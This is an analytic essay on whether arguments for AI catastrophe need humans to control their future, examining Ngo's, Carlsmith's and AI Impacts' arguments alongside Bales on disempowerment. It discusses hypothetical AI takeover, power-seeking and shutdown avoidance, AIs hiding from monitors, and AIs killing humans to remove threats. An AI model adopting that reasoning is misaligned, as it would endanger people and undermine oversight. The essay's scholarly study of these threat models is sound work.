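# Do arguments for AI catastrophe need humans to be in control of their future, or only human survival and interests?

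## What is the argument, and what is the objection that humans never had control?

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that AI much more capable than people could cause a catastrophe as bad, or nearly as bad, as human extinction. They often describe the danger as a loss of control, because they think humans now decide where their future goes and machines might come to decide it instead. Critics reply that nobody has ever decided where humanity's future goes, so humanity has no such control to lose. If the critics are right, either the argument fails or "control" was a loose name for other things that people do have and could lose, such as their lives, their well-being or their share of the world's resources.

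Industrialisation is an example of what the critics have in mind. No parliament voted to move Britain, and later much of the world, from farming to factory work. Malthus and Ricardo, leading economists of the time, expected growth to end in a stationary state. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie said in a Five Books interview that people at the time noticed many separate changes in behaviour, but she thinks they did not realise that these would make the world more and more different from its past. The economist Robin Hanson, in *No One Rules The World*, complains that his audiences suppose changes as big as the farming and industrial revolutions could not happen if most people opposed them. He thinks new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever everyone else thought, because large numbers of people find it very hard to coordinate.

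To see how AI could take that kind of decision away, we need to distinguish steering from influence, which people often confuse. Humanity *steers* when it chooses as a whole where its future goes and reliably gets there. It has *influence* to the degree that outcomes would differ if human choices differed, even when nobody chose the outcome. People in the nineteenth century did very little steering but had a great deal of influence. If British investors had preferred land to mills, or Parliament had not restricted child labour in the textile trade, the factory age would have come later or looked different. People could also lose from these changes without ever having steered them. The hand-loom weavers of northern England had no say in the coming of the power loom, and the fact that they had never controlled the direction of the textile industry did not make up for their falling wages.

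Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas give a milder account of the same history in *The Choice Transition* (2024). They observe that a world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is hardly what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. They blame limited foresight and weak coordination, but because they see both as matters of degree, they think humanity has a little control over its future today and might one day have much more.

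### The second-species argument

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) makes the argument most exposed to the objection that humans never had control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs well across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ngo argues that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. In his view, AIs will eventually outperform humans at the tasks that keep humans in that position. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

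The argument draws on a comparison with the great apes, which Ngo credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls it the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans leave them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans might come to depend on machines in the same way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, opening a series of essays on otherness and control, reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. He adds that the logic is far from airtight.

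Carlsmith's caution is fair. Humans will build their successors, if they build them, and can try to shape what those successors want, whereas gorillas had no influence on human motives. For this dispute, though, it matters more that gorillas never steered their future and had no plans for humans to overturn. They lost forest, numbers and safety to humans, and their own behaviour now makes much less difference to how they fare. Anyone who finds their position alarming is therefore alarmed by something other than a loss of steering.

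Ngo replaces the comparison with four premises, which he states in his introduction, defends over four chapters, and restates more fully in his conclusion.

| Premise | As Ngo first states it | What he adds in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. | Intelligence here means skill at using general cognitive abilities to understand the world. |
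| Agency | Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. | The goals will be long-term too. Many training environments reinforce goal-directedness, and goals sometimes widen in scope as they generalise. |
| Misalignment | The AIs will aim at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards, at the expense of human goals. | This is the default, because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. |
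| Control | The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future. | They would do it through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. How far depends on the speed of AI development, the transparency of the systems, the limits on their deployment and the quality of human cooperation. |

Ngo does not offer this as a proof. His claim is that there is a "significant chance" of all four coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, and he ranks his own confidence. He trusts the premise about intelligence most, then the one about control, then misalignment, then agency, in each case supposing the earlier premises to be true. That makes the chance of the whole a product:

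P(all four) = P(intelligence) × P(agency, given intelligence) × P(misalignment, given both) × P(control, given all three)

He assigns no probabilities to the argument. Four steps at 80 per cent each would give about 41 per cent, so someone could be fairly confident in every premise and still think the conclusion slightly less likely than not. He also worries that his case for the agency and misalignment premises relies too much on treating AIs like people, though he doubts that anyone can reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so to some degree.

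The premise about control ranks second in Ngo's confidence, yet it contains the phrase whose meaning is least settled. His chapter on control is about how power would shift from humans to AIs. He concedes that greater intelligence is not enough on its own, since one modern human with all of today's knowledge would probably not take over the world if placed in the Stone Age. AIs might do better by gaining influence inside existing companies and governments until people could no longer recover their position, or a single system could make technological breakthroughs that let it seize power outright. Ngo then discusses the factors in the last row of the table. The chapter covers much of what would make it easier or harder for AIs to gain power, but in it Ngo doesn't define "control of humanity's future" or explain who has that control now.

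Ngo is not unusual in leaving control undefined. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss the loss of control at length do not first establish what control is or what exactly people would lose. They propose that being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Ngo's wording gives some clues to what he means. When he writes of the control that humans already have, he is comparing humans with other species, and a species can affect the world more than all the others do without steering its own future. His control premise says that AIs would *gain* something. He says that humans would *lose* something only in his introductory passage, and there the thing lost is an ability to create a valuable future. A critic who says that humans never steered their future can object to that passage. It is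 less clear that the same objection works against the premise, since an AI could in principle come to steer a future that nobody had steered before.

Ngo later published many of the comments he received on a draft of his report. In one of them, the moral philosopher Will MacAskill tries to sum up the worry. His "Claim 1" is that history will become mainly the story of AI systems doing things, and that these will probably not be things that you, the reader, want. Both predictions could come true even if humans, while they were the main actors in history, had never steered it.

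Nobody chose industrialisation, but it consisted of things people did, such as digging coal, lending money, passing laws and moving to Manchester. On MacAskill's wording, that would change. But as Hanson points out, the world already contains plenty that most people dislike, so "not things you want" has to mean something much worse than the usual disappointments for the result to count as a catastrophe. MacAskill sets no threshold, and any restatement of the argument that drops the word "control" will have to supply one.

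### Misalignment, takeover and existential catastrophe

Three terms recur in this debate, and each builds in a different kind of loss.

An AI system is *misaligned* when its goals conflict with what the people affected by it want. Ngo similarly describes misaligned AIs as aiming at outcomes that are not desirable by our standards. The definition refers to the people affected because an AI that faithfully carried out a tyrant's wishes would be aligned with the tyrant but misaligned with everyone he ruled. Misalignment alone is not enough to cause serious harm, because a misaligned system may be too weak to act on its goals.

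An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems seize power in a way that disempowers humanity. Chin and colleagues observe that most talk of losing control to AI is about this sort of event, in which highly capable and misaligned systems seize power. "Disempower" is ambiguous, and they report that the philosopher Adam Bales separates domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. AIs dominate people when they actively exercise power over them. They incapacitate people when they undermine people's power to get desirable things. They disenfranchise people when they play the key part in determining humanity's future, whether or not they give anyone orders. Disenfranchisement is closest to the critics' complaint, since it concerns who determines the future. A person whom AIs had locked up or impoverished could complain of domination or incapacitation without any theory about who controlled the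 world before.

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys most of the value that humanity's long-term future could have had. Human extinction is the clearest example. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. On his definition, an existential catastrophe can also occur without extinction, if a civilisation stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins itself. In each case, the loss is the difference between the future that happens and the far better one that could have happened.

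Toby Ord, also a philosopher, gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020): an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By potential he means all the futures that remain open to humanity, including those it does not yet have the means to reach. A great and permanent reduction in humanity's access to good futures is enough, even if some remain possible. He counts extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes.

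Neither definition mentions control. Judged by either, industrialisation was no existential catastrophe, although nobody steered it, because desirable futures remained possible afterwards and some of them became easier to reach. Missing control is therefore not enough for catastrophe. A takeover is not enough either, so far as the definitions go: whether one counts depends on what the AIs would then make of the future. Ngo's argument closes that gap with the premise about misalignment. AIs that pursue outcomes which are bad by human standards, and that have the power to bring them about, will leave little of the value that Bostrom and Ord want to protect. (Ord's talk of futures "open to" humanity does raise a harder question, about a good future that AIs chose and people merely received.)

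### The no-control objection

The critics' reasoning has three steps:

1. People can lose only what they have.
2. Humanity has never steered its future.
3. So AI cannot take the steering of that future away from humanity.

The engineer Edward A. Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, states the objection in almost these words: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Peter Lunenfeld, who teaches design and media arts at UCLA, similarly told the Pew Research Center that humans have rarely or never been in charge of important decisions.

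Lee gives two arguments for his conclusion. First, he asks who "we" are, and finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. Second, he argues that even the people who make technology do not control it. Engineers like to think that they deliberately design their products, an illusion Lee calls "digital creationism" and admits he held for most of his forty years in the field. He now thinks that technology evolves and that engineers are the source of its mutations. He borrows the example of Brittany's fishing boats from the French philosopher Alain. Builders copy earlier boats, but nobody copies the bad ones because they sink, so one could say that the sea shapes the boats. Lee suggests that, similarly, teenagers may have done more than software engineers to shape Facebook.

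Lee still thinks people have some power over technology. He ends by recommending that they nudge it through incentives, penalties and public education, and remarks that gentle nudges can turn even a supertanker. Nudging is a form of influence, like the influence people in the nineteenth century had over their factories. Lee therefore denies that humans steer technology but accepts that their actions make a difference, and the objection relies only on the denial.

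The objection is logically sound enough if "control" means steering wherever it occurs. It remains unclear how much of the case for worry it affects. The objection is serious if Ngo's argument needs the claim that humans steer their future now. If "control" merely stood in for something else, a writer should be able to name that instead and keep the argument.

In an AI catastrophe, people could plausibly lose any of three things. They could lose *survival*, if AIs killed all or nearly all of them. They could lose *welfare*, if they lived on but much worse than they otherwise would have. Or they could lose *resources and influence*, if they were left with little of the world's wealth, land and energy, and their choices made little difference to what happens. People have all three now. A critic who thinks nobody ever controlled the world's course can still agree that some eight billion people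 are alive, that they can be well or badly off, and that they own most of what can be owned.

Replacing "control" with another word in the argument proves nothing unless the new premise makes sense, is supported by the original evidence or by new evidence, and still leads, together with the other premises, to the conclusion that AI could be catastrophic. For example, Ngo writes that humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species. If we replace control with survival, the premise becomes that humans survive better than any other species, which is false, or at least disputable, since bacteria may survive better. If we use influence instead, the premise is true and still explains why a more capable newcomer would be a threat.

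## Which premises use the idea of control?

Replacing "control" with "influence" fixes one of Ngo's sentences about humans and other species. Fixing a whole argument this way is harder, because "control", "power" and "disempowerment" have different meanings in different premises. Critics who say that humans never had control are using only one of these meanings, so we should separate the meanings before testing any premise.

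### Control over AI systems, steering and influence

Much of the technical and official writing on AI uses "loss of control" narrowly, for cases where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a particular AI system. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use it this way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks. Chin and colleagues summarise their meaning as AI systems that operate outside human control. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, follows that year's UK AI Safety Summit and uses the phrase for risks from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values. She includes misaligned AIs that seek power among these risks.

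People can lose this kind of control even when the fate of the species is not at stake. Chin and colleagues give the example of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that were working on code at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, inadvertently caused a shutdown and disrupted communications around the world. Somebody was supposed to be controlling those agents, whatever we think about who controls history. Lee, for example, denies that engineers direct the evolution of technology but can still believe that an engineer can switch off a server.

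*Steering* is much more demanding. Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, with several conditions. Someone who resolves to travel faster than light is not in control, because the goal is unattainable. Luck does not count, which rules out planning to win the lottery. Wanting something that will happen anyway, such as the sunrise, does not count either. Control over a particular thing is also not enough, since, they remark, a farmer who cannot cook will stay hungry however good his harvest.

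They also say that whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, and must keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, and the people and systems working for them must pull in compatible directions. Britain in 1800 would have failed the first condition, since it had no goal of becoming an industrial society. It was also poor at sensing what was happening, since Malthus and Ricardo expected growth to run out.

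This definition applies to groups of any size, since a company can set a goal and reach it, and so can a much looser group. Chin and colleagues give the example of Nicolas Bourbaki, the name under which a circle of mathematicians published from the 1930s onwards. The mathematicians set out to reformulate modern mathematics rigorously and abstractly, and were held together by a shared idea of what mathematics should be. Steering is control of this sort by humanity as a whole. Lee's question about who "we" are is a good one to ask about humanity, but not about a firm or a circle of mathematicians. Chin and colleagues would not accept that humanity has no control, because they treat control as a matter of degree even for humanity and worry that AI might gradually erode it.

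*Influence* requires no shared goal. Commuters who each decide to drive to work cause a traffic jam that none of them wanted. They do not steer the traffic, but the jam would be shorter if more of them took the train. If the city handed its roads to a scheduling system that ignored where anyone wanted to go, the commuters would lose influence that mattered to them, even though they had never been in charge of the traffic.

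The objection that humans don't control their future denies only that they steer it. Lee and Hanson both assume that people have influence, and neither needs to deny that people can turn machines off.

People can also lose control of AI systems without losing influence over the future, or lose that influence while the systems still obey them. A rogue program on a forgotten server would be outside anyone's control, but humanity's influence on the future would be much the same as before. A billion perfectly obedient AIs, each doing what its owner asked, might leave humanity as a whole no better at steering its future than it was in 1800, and possibly worse. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems would lead to losing the ability to shape the world, although it is not always clear how. Using the same phrase for both can hide the need to explain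 how one leads to the other.

### Three ways to disempower people

The word *disempower* is ambiguous too, so saying that AIs might disempower humanity does not avoid the problem. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales approaches his three kinds of disempowerment through an old distinction in political philosophy between power *over* people, roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and power *to* do things, the capacity to take a broad range of actions.

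Having power over people does not always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and to further their skills and careers. Power over others becomes *domination* when it is illegitimate. Some philosophers think that being able to push people around is enough for domination, even if nobody uses that ability, and Bales accepts that very capable AIs would probably dominate us in that sense. He focuses on the less obvious question of whether they would exercise the power.

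*Incapacitation* is a loss of power to do things, in particular to build a flourishing life. AIs would incapacitate people in this sense by leaving them unable to get food and shelter, form friendships or make their lives meaningful. An AI system could do this without giving anyone orders, for example by buying up or poisoning all the farmland.

*Disenfranchisement* happens when humanity loses whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation. Chin and colleagues summarise it as AIs coming to play the key role in determining humanity's future, which makes it sound as if humans lose the ability to steer. Bales's own definition is more modest. It concerns only influence, compared with what humans would have had without the AIs, and that influence can come through democratic consultation, the whims of a single dictator or any other process in which humans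 play a central role. On this definition Victorian Britain was not disenfranchised, although it was not steering anything. A critic can therefore accept that humans never steered and still agree that AIs could disenfranchise them.

These distinctions expose a bad argument that is easy to make without noticing:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AIs will gain power.
3. So humans will lose power.

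The claim that one party's gain in power is another's loss holds for domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. It doesn't hold for the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do far more, while her patients can also do more because they are alive. Bales points out that AIs are usually expected to gain the power to do things, because money, computers and technology will probably help an AI achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. The argument therefore uses "power" in two senses, and its conclusion does not follow.

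We can repair the argument by showing that AIs would come to dominate people, or that AIs' growing power to do things would reduce people's own power to do things. Bales finds that each repair needs more assumptions. AIs might want power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But weak AIs could not get it, and extremely capable ones might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from humans, so the case is strongest in a middle range of capability that he calls the "Goldilocks zone". Even there, force would have to work better than trade, and between human nations it often does not.

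AIs that seek only the power to do things can still leave people worse off if they take what people need. Whether they do depends partly on the scope of their goals. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that must advise on one trade within the next minute with one that aims to make money without limit, by any means and forever. The first has little use for the rest of the economy, while the second can always use more resources. He thinks it is an open question whether AIs will have such ambitious goals, and calls the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative. None of his repairs to the argument depends on humans having been in control.

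Bales mostly sets aside the separate question of how bad any of this would be. The most recent critic to take it up is Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who doubts the standard case for AI catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he credits Bales with showing that disempowerment, in many senses of the word, could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. That overstates what Bales sets out to show, but Bales's cases do support the point. Bales describes AIs that gain power over people by growing rich and employing them, which might help those people build good lives. He also imagines AIs building a civilisation across the Milky Way while humans keep most of the Earth's resources, so that humanity has no say in the overall course of civilisation but might still live comfortably.

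Thorstad makes a related complaint about mathematical work on the subject. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, concerns an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They define the power that the agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the total the agent would collect by acting as well as possible from there on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count, and E is an average over the reward schemes the agent might have. Power therefore measures how well the agent could do, on average, across the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give the agent at least as much power on most ways of reshuffling the rewards. Shutdown leaves the agent one option, so on most reshufflings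 it does better to avoid being shut down.

The theorem's formula measures an AI's power to achieve goals and includes no other party. An AI could raise its score enormously while humans lost nothing, and Thorstad adds that it might be collecting power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. The theorem therefore gives no direct support to claims about AI dominating, incapacitating or disenfranchising humans.

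### Carlsmith's six premises

Thorstad criticises the fullest argument of this kind, which Carlsmith (2021) makes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks how likely misaligned, power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divides the answer into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

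Carlsmith has in mind systems with three properties, which he calls *APS systems*, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans well but does not qualify because it does not model anything beyond the board.

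The short labels in the table are Thorstad's. Each credence is the probability Carlsmith gives a premise if all the earlier ones are true, and the last column is the product of the credences up to and including that row.

| Premise | What Carlsmith claims will be true by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build APS systems, and can afford to. | 65% | 65% |
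| Incentives | They have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
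| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent and asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He suspected that the true figure was a percentage point or two higher, because AIs might seek power in ways that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he did not publish new probabilities for the individual premises.

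He is less careful with the word "power" than with the numbers. In a footnote, he defines power, roughly, as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, which is the power to do things. In his abstract, however, AIs will seek power "over humans", while in the full statement of the argument they seek power "in unintended and high-impact ways". A reader who combined the abstract's wording with the footnote's definition would come close to the bad argument that Bales describes.

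Carlsmith avoids that mistake by treating the growth from seeking power to disempowering humanity as a separate premise, to which he assigns a probability of only 40 per cent. He notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which falls far short of ending human power. To gain power, AI systems may also have to hide from monitors, find computing power, raise money and persuade people to work for them, and people may notice and respond at any stage.

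### Losing control through inferiority

A shorter argument puts control in the open. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, published it on its wiki in 2024, with Katja Grace as the primary author. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) begins with cars. Humans may soon find driving a car themselves disadvantageous, and so do it rarely, and the same may happen wherever people now use their judgement. The argument has five steps:

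1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. So people will probably hand over most decisions to them wherever competence matters.
3. AIs will also often be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because better decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AIs make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad by the standards of human values.

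AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if AIs do not think better than people but are merely faster or cheaper. The main counterargument on the same page is that owning vastly superior software does not generally seem to disempower people. A satellite-navigation program, for example, makes hundreds of choices about the route, but the driver chooses the destination.

### What happens when we replace the word

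The *restatement test* replaces any mention of control in a premise, or a word such as "disempower" that might mean control, with survival, welfare, or resources and influence. The test is whether the new premise makes sense, the evidence still supports it, and the conclusion still follows. The table gives the results for both arguments. "Unaffected" means only that the premise does not depend on humans steering their future, and the premise may still be false.

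| Argument | Premise | Sense of control or power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Possibility | None | Unaffected |
| Power-seeking | Incentives | None | Unaffected |
| Power-seeking | Alignment difficulty | Control over AI systems | Unaffected: people have some of this control and could lose it |
| Power-seeking | Power-seeking | Power to achieve goals | Unaffected: the threshold is already in dollars |
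| Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Domination, incapacitation or disenfranchisement, left open | Passes almost unchanged for resources and influence. For survival and welfare it makes sense but needs more evidence. |
| Power-seeking | Catastrophe | The same, left open | Passes easily for survival, and for welfare if the loss is severe and permanent. For resources and influence it needs a reason to expect that AIs would use them badly. |
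| Inferiority | 1. Competence | None | Unaffected |
| Inferiority | 2. Handing over decisions | Influence | Unaffected |
| Inferiority | 3. Manipulation | Influence | Unaffected |
| Inferiority | 4. Loss of control | Steering | For survival and welfare it does not follow from steps 1 to 3. For influence it follows only if the AIs ignore what people want. |
| Inferiority | 5. Bad future | Steering | Passes easily for survival and severe losses of welfare. For influence it needs a premise about misalignment. |

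Most of the premises don't depend on humans controlling their future. The critics could be entirely right about human history without undermining the claims that people will be able to build very capable AIs, that they will want to, and that such systems may be hard to align. When Carlsmith defends the alignment premise, he discusses control of an AI's objectives, its capabilities and the circumstances in which it works. One of his examples is a system managing an electrical grid that, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. The designers have failed to control the system, regardless of whether anyone controls the future.

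The difficulties are mostly in the last two premises of each argument, which the literature also covers least. Carlsmith focuses on the premises from incentives to disempowerment, discusses the other two briefly, and admits that he has not thought very much about the last. Like Carlsmith, Hadshar separates disempowerment from existential catastrophe at the end of the argument, but reviews the evidence only for misalignment and power-seeking. Bales thinks that writers have comparatively neglected the step from powerful AIs to powerless humans. The literature contains a good deal of careful work on whether AIs might seek power, but much less on what exactly people would lose if AIs got it, or why that would be so bad.

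The five-step argument is the most vulnerable to the critics' objection. If "control" means steering, then on their view the loss of control in step 4 cannot happen, because humans have none to lose. Step 5 is also in doubt, as the example of industrialisation suggested, because if it were true and humans had never steered, every century so far should have turned out badly.

Using "influence" in both steps makes the argument more reasonable, but also makes it clear that a premise is missing. AIs could make nearly every decision and still leave people with a great deal of influence, if their decisions depended on what people wanted. This is the point of the counterargument about software. To get from AIs making the decisions to a bad future, the argument also needs the premise that AIs will be misaligned, meaning that they will not reliably do what people want. Ngo and Carlsmith both include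 this premise. The five steps do not, apart from the suggestion in step 3 that AIs might make decisions that nobody delegated to them.

The missing premise does appear in one of the quotations AI Impacts collects from people it thinks probably endorse the argument. In it, Ajeya Cotra, who has written widely on AI risk, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run the company until he grows up. Many people apply, and he can't tell which would look after his interests and which merely interview well.

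Cotra compares humans trying to train systems much smarter than themselves to a child picking a manager for his company. The child has never run the company and couldn't if he tried, and this may be his first decision about it. If the manager emptied the accounts, the child would still lose a fortune and a say in how people use it, so the analogy holds even if humans have no control to lose.

Restating Carlsmith's last two premises is harder, because a reading of "disempowerment" that makes one easier to believe tends to make the other harder to believe. If the word means losing resources and influence, the premise that AIs will disempower humanity hardly needs rewriting. Carlsmith's definition of power covers such things, and most of the ways he lists for AIs to gain power involve gaining money, computers, infrastructure, labour or political influence. But then the premise that disempowerment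 would be a catastrophe needs an argument, since people can lose most of the world's wealth without the future becoming worthless.

Carlsmith mainly argues that we have little reason to expect AIs to want good things just because they are intelligent. He suggests that a machine programmed to try to lose at chess will not discover, as it becomes more intelligent, that it ought to try to win. He also thinks that if humans ever share power with AIs, humans should be the ones to choose that. This second reason does use something like the idea of humans steering their future.

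If "disempowerment" means death, the catastrophe premise becomes very plausible. Most people would grant it, though Thorstad lists philosophers who have argued that a world without humanity would not be a catastrophe, because adding happy people to the world does not make it better, because our descendants might suffer, or because whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. But the preceding premise becomes harder to defend, because AIs can disempower people without killing them. Carlsmith calls widespread destruction, and even extinction, one "salient route", and adds that AIs could also gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

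A careless author could use "disempowerment" to mean a loss of influence when arguing that it is likely, and extinction when arguing that it would be catastrophic. Each premise would then be plausible by itself, but the argument would be invalid for much the same reason as the one Bales criticizes. The term has to mean the same thing in the disempowerment premise and the catastrophe premise.

### How much the last premise costs

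Carlsmith's premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe has little effect on his estimate of the total risk. It lowers the product of his credences from 5.4 per cent to 5.1 per cent, so certainty about it would raise his total only to 5.4 per cent. Certainty that alignment would be difficult, with nothing else changed, would raise it to 12.8 per cent. His later increase to more than 10 per cent must therefore have come almost entirely from something other than the catastrophe premise.

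The premise lowers Carlsmith's total only slightly because he is so sure of it, even though "disempowerment" could mean several things. Someone who took it to mean a loss of resources and influence, and who thought such a loss as likely as not to be an existential catastrophe, would put 50 per cent in the last row and get 2.7 per cent overall. Someone who thought that a comfortable humanity with no say in the wider universe had lost nothing of great value might go far lower. A reader who doubts that losing control is itself a catastrophe could therefore greatly lower Carlsmith's total without disputing anything he says about the AIs themselves.

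If extinction replaced disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument, the probability of the last premise could rise from 95 per cent to at most 100. Extinction would then need a probability of at least 38 per cent to keep his total of about 5 per cent. Carlsmith gives disempowerment 40 per cent at the same point in the argument, and extinction cannot be more likely than that, because it also disempowers everyone it kills. So AIs would have to kill nearly everyone in about nineteen of every twenty futures in which they permanently disempower humanity.

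## Can the argument rest on human survival alone?

Misaligned AIs could seize power over the world and still leave people alive in it. An argument that rests on survival has to rule that out. With "nearly all humans die" in place of "humans lose control", the arguments of Ngo and Carlsmith become something like this:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves, which make plans and pursue goals.
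2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Those systems will gain enough power to kill nearly everyone.
4. They will then kill nearly everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of something else.
5. So nearly all humans will die.

Step 5 would be a catastrophe on almost any view, except that of people who would be content with worthy successors. The critics' objection does not apply either, since humanity has survived for some 300,000 years without steering its future. But the argument then depends on step 4. Ngo's and Carlsmith's arguments require AIs to gain power and to want the wrong things. The survival version also requires them to kill people when they could ignore, trade with or keep them.

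*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes what the paper calls mere loss of control, in which AIs govern but allow people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. An argument from survival alone would have to exclude the loss of autonomy as well, and the paper points out that doom becomes less probable the more strictly it is defined.

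Cappelen and colleagues also ask how good AIs would have to be for humanity to survive. AIs would only need to have no reason to destroy people, perhaps because they were more interested in mathematics or space travel. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last, because AIs need hardware and energy that people want too, and people will keep trying to control them. They add that if a harmless system left for space, AI companies would build another that they could exploit. These are good reasons to expect conflict but weaker reasons to expect death, and Cappelen and colleagues decline to discuss exactly how AIs would destroy humanity, which step 4 depends on.

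### Killing people to remove a threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at practically every mental task, would almost certainly kill everyone. Soares gave the basic reasoning in an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he considered what an AI would do with people if it did not care about them either way.

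One of Soares's answers is that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if humans alone were not. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to take people apart than to police them all or protect everything it built from whatever they invented next.

Paul Christiano, who led early work on training AI systems with human feedback, replied beneath the essay that this depends on how powerful the AI is. A weak AI might struggle to make itself safe from people without killing them, or might threaten them and carry out the threat. He thinks people would pose a negligible danger to a very powerful AI, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. Another commenter said that several superintelligent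 guards for every human would use little energy compared with what keeps the human alive.

Bales's point about the Goldilocks zone supports Christiano here, although Bales is writing about domination, not extinction. AIs in that middle range have a reason to keep people alive, because they can use human labour, and a reason to kill people, because they fear human interference. The fear would fade as the AIs grew stronger. Bales suggests that an AI might oppress people for a time, then leave them alone once they neither threatened it nor had anything to offer. He also allows that AIs might never pass through the middle range.

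Violence would be risky even for an AI in that range. People would fight back with whatever AIs they still controlled, and if several AIs were competing for power, some might side with humans. If people had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, AIs might decide that taking Earth was not worth the retaliation and take the rest of the galaxy instead. An AI could get much of what it wanted from people with less risk by trading, and trade gives both sides something to lose by fighting.

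Bales mentions a complication from economics. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each partner then matters less. Bales infers that trade might do most for peace in a world with only one advanced AI. But people would also have the fewest AI allies in that world.

Soares doubts that trade would protect people for long. People kept many horses until the car replaced them, and he thinks the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. A sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment. Trade therefore helps people in the same middle range of AI capability where fear might lead an AI to kill them. Beyond that range, they would depend on the AI caring about them.

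In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tries to quantify these possibilities, though he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Leaving aside futures in which industry run by AIs has already wiped people out, he guesses that AIs killing people to win or keep power would cause the deaths of about a quarter of the world's population on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

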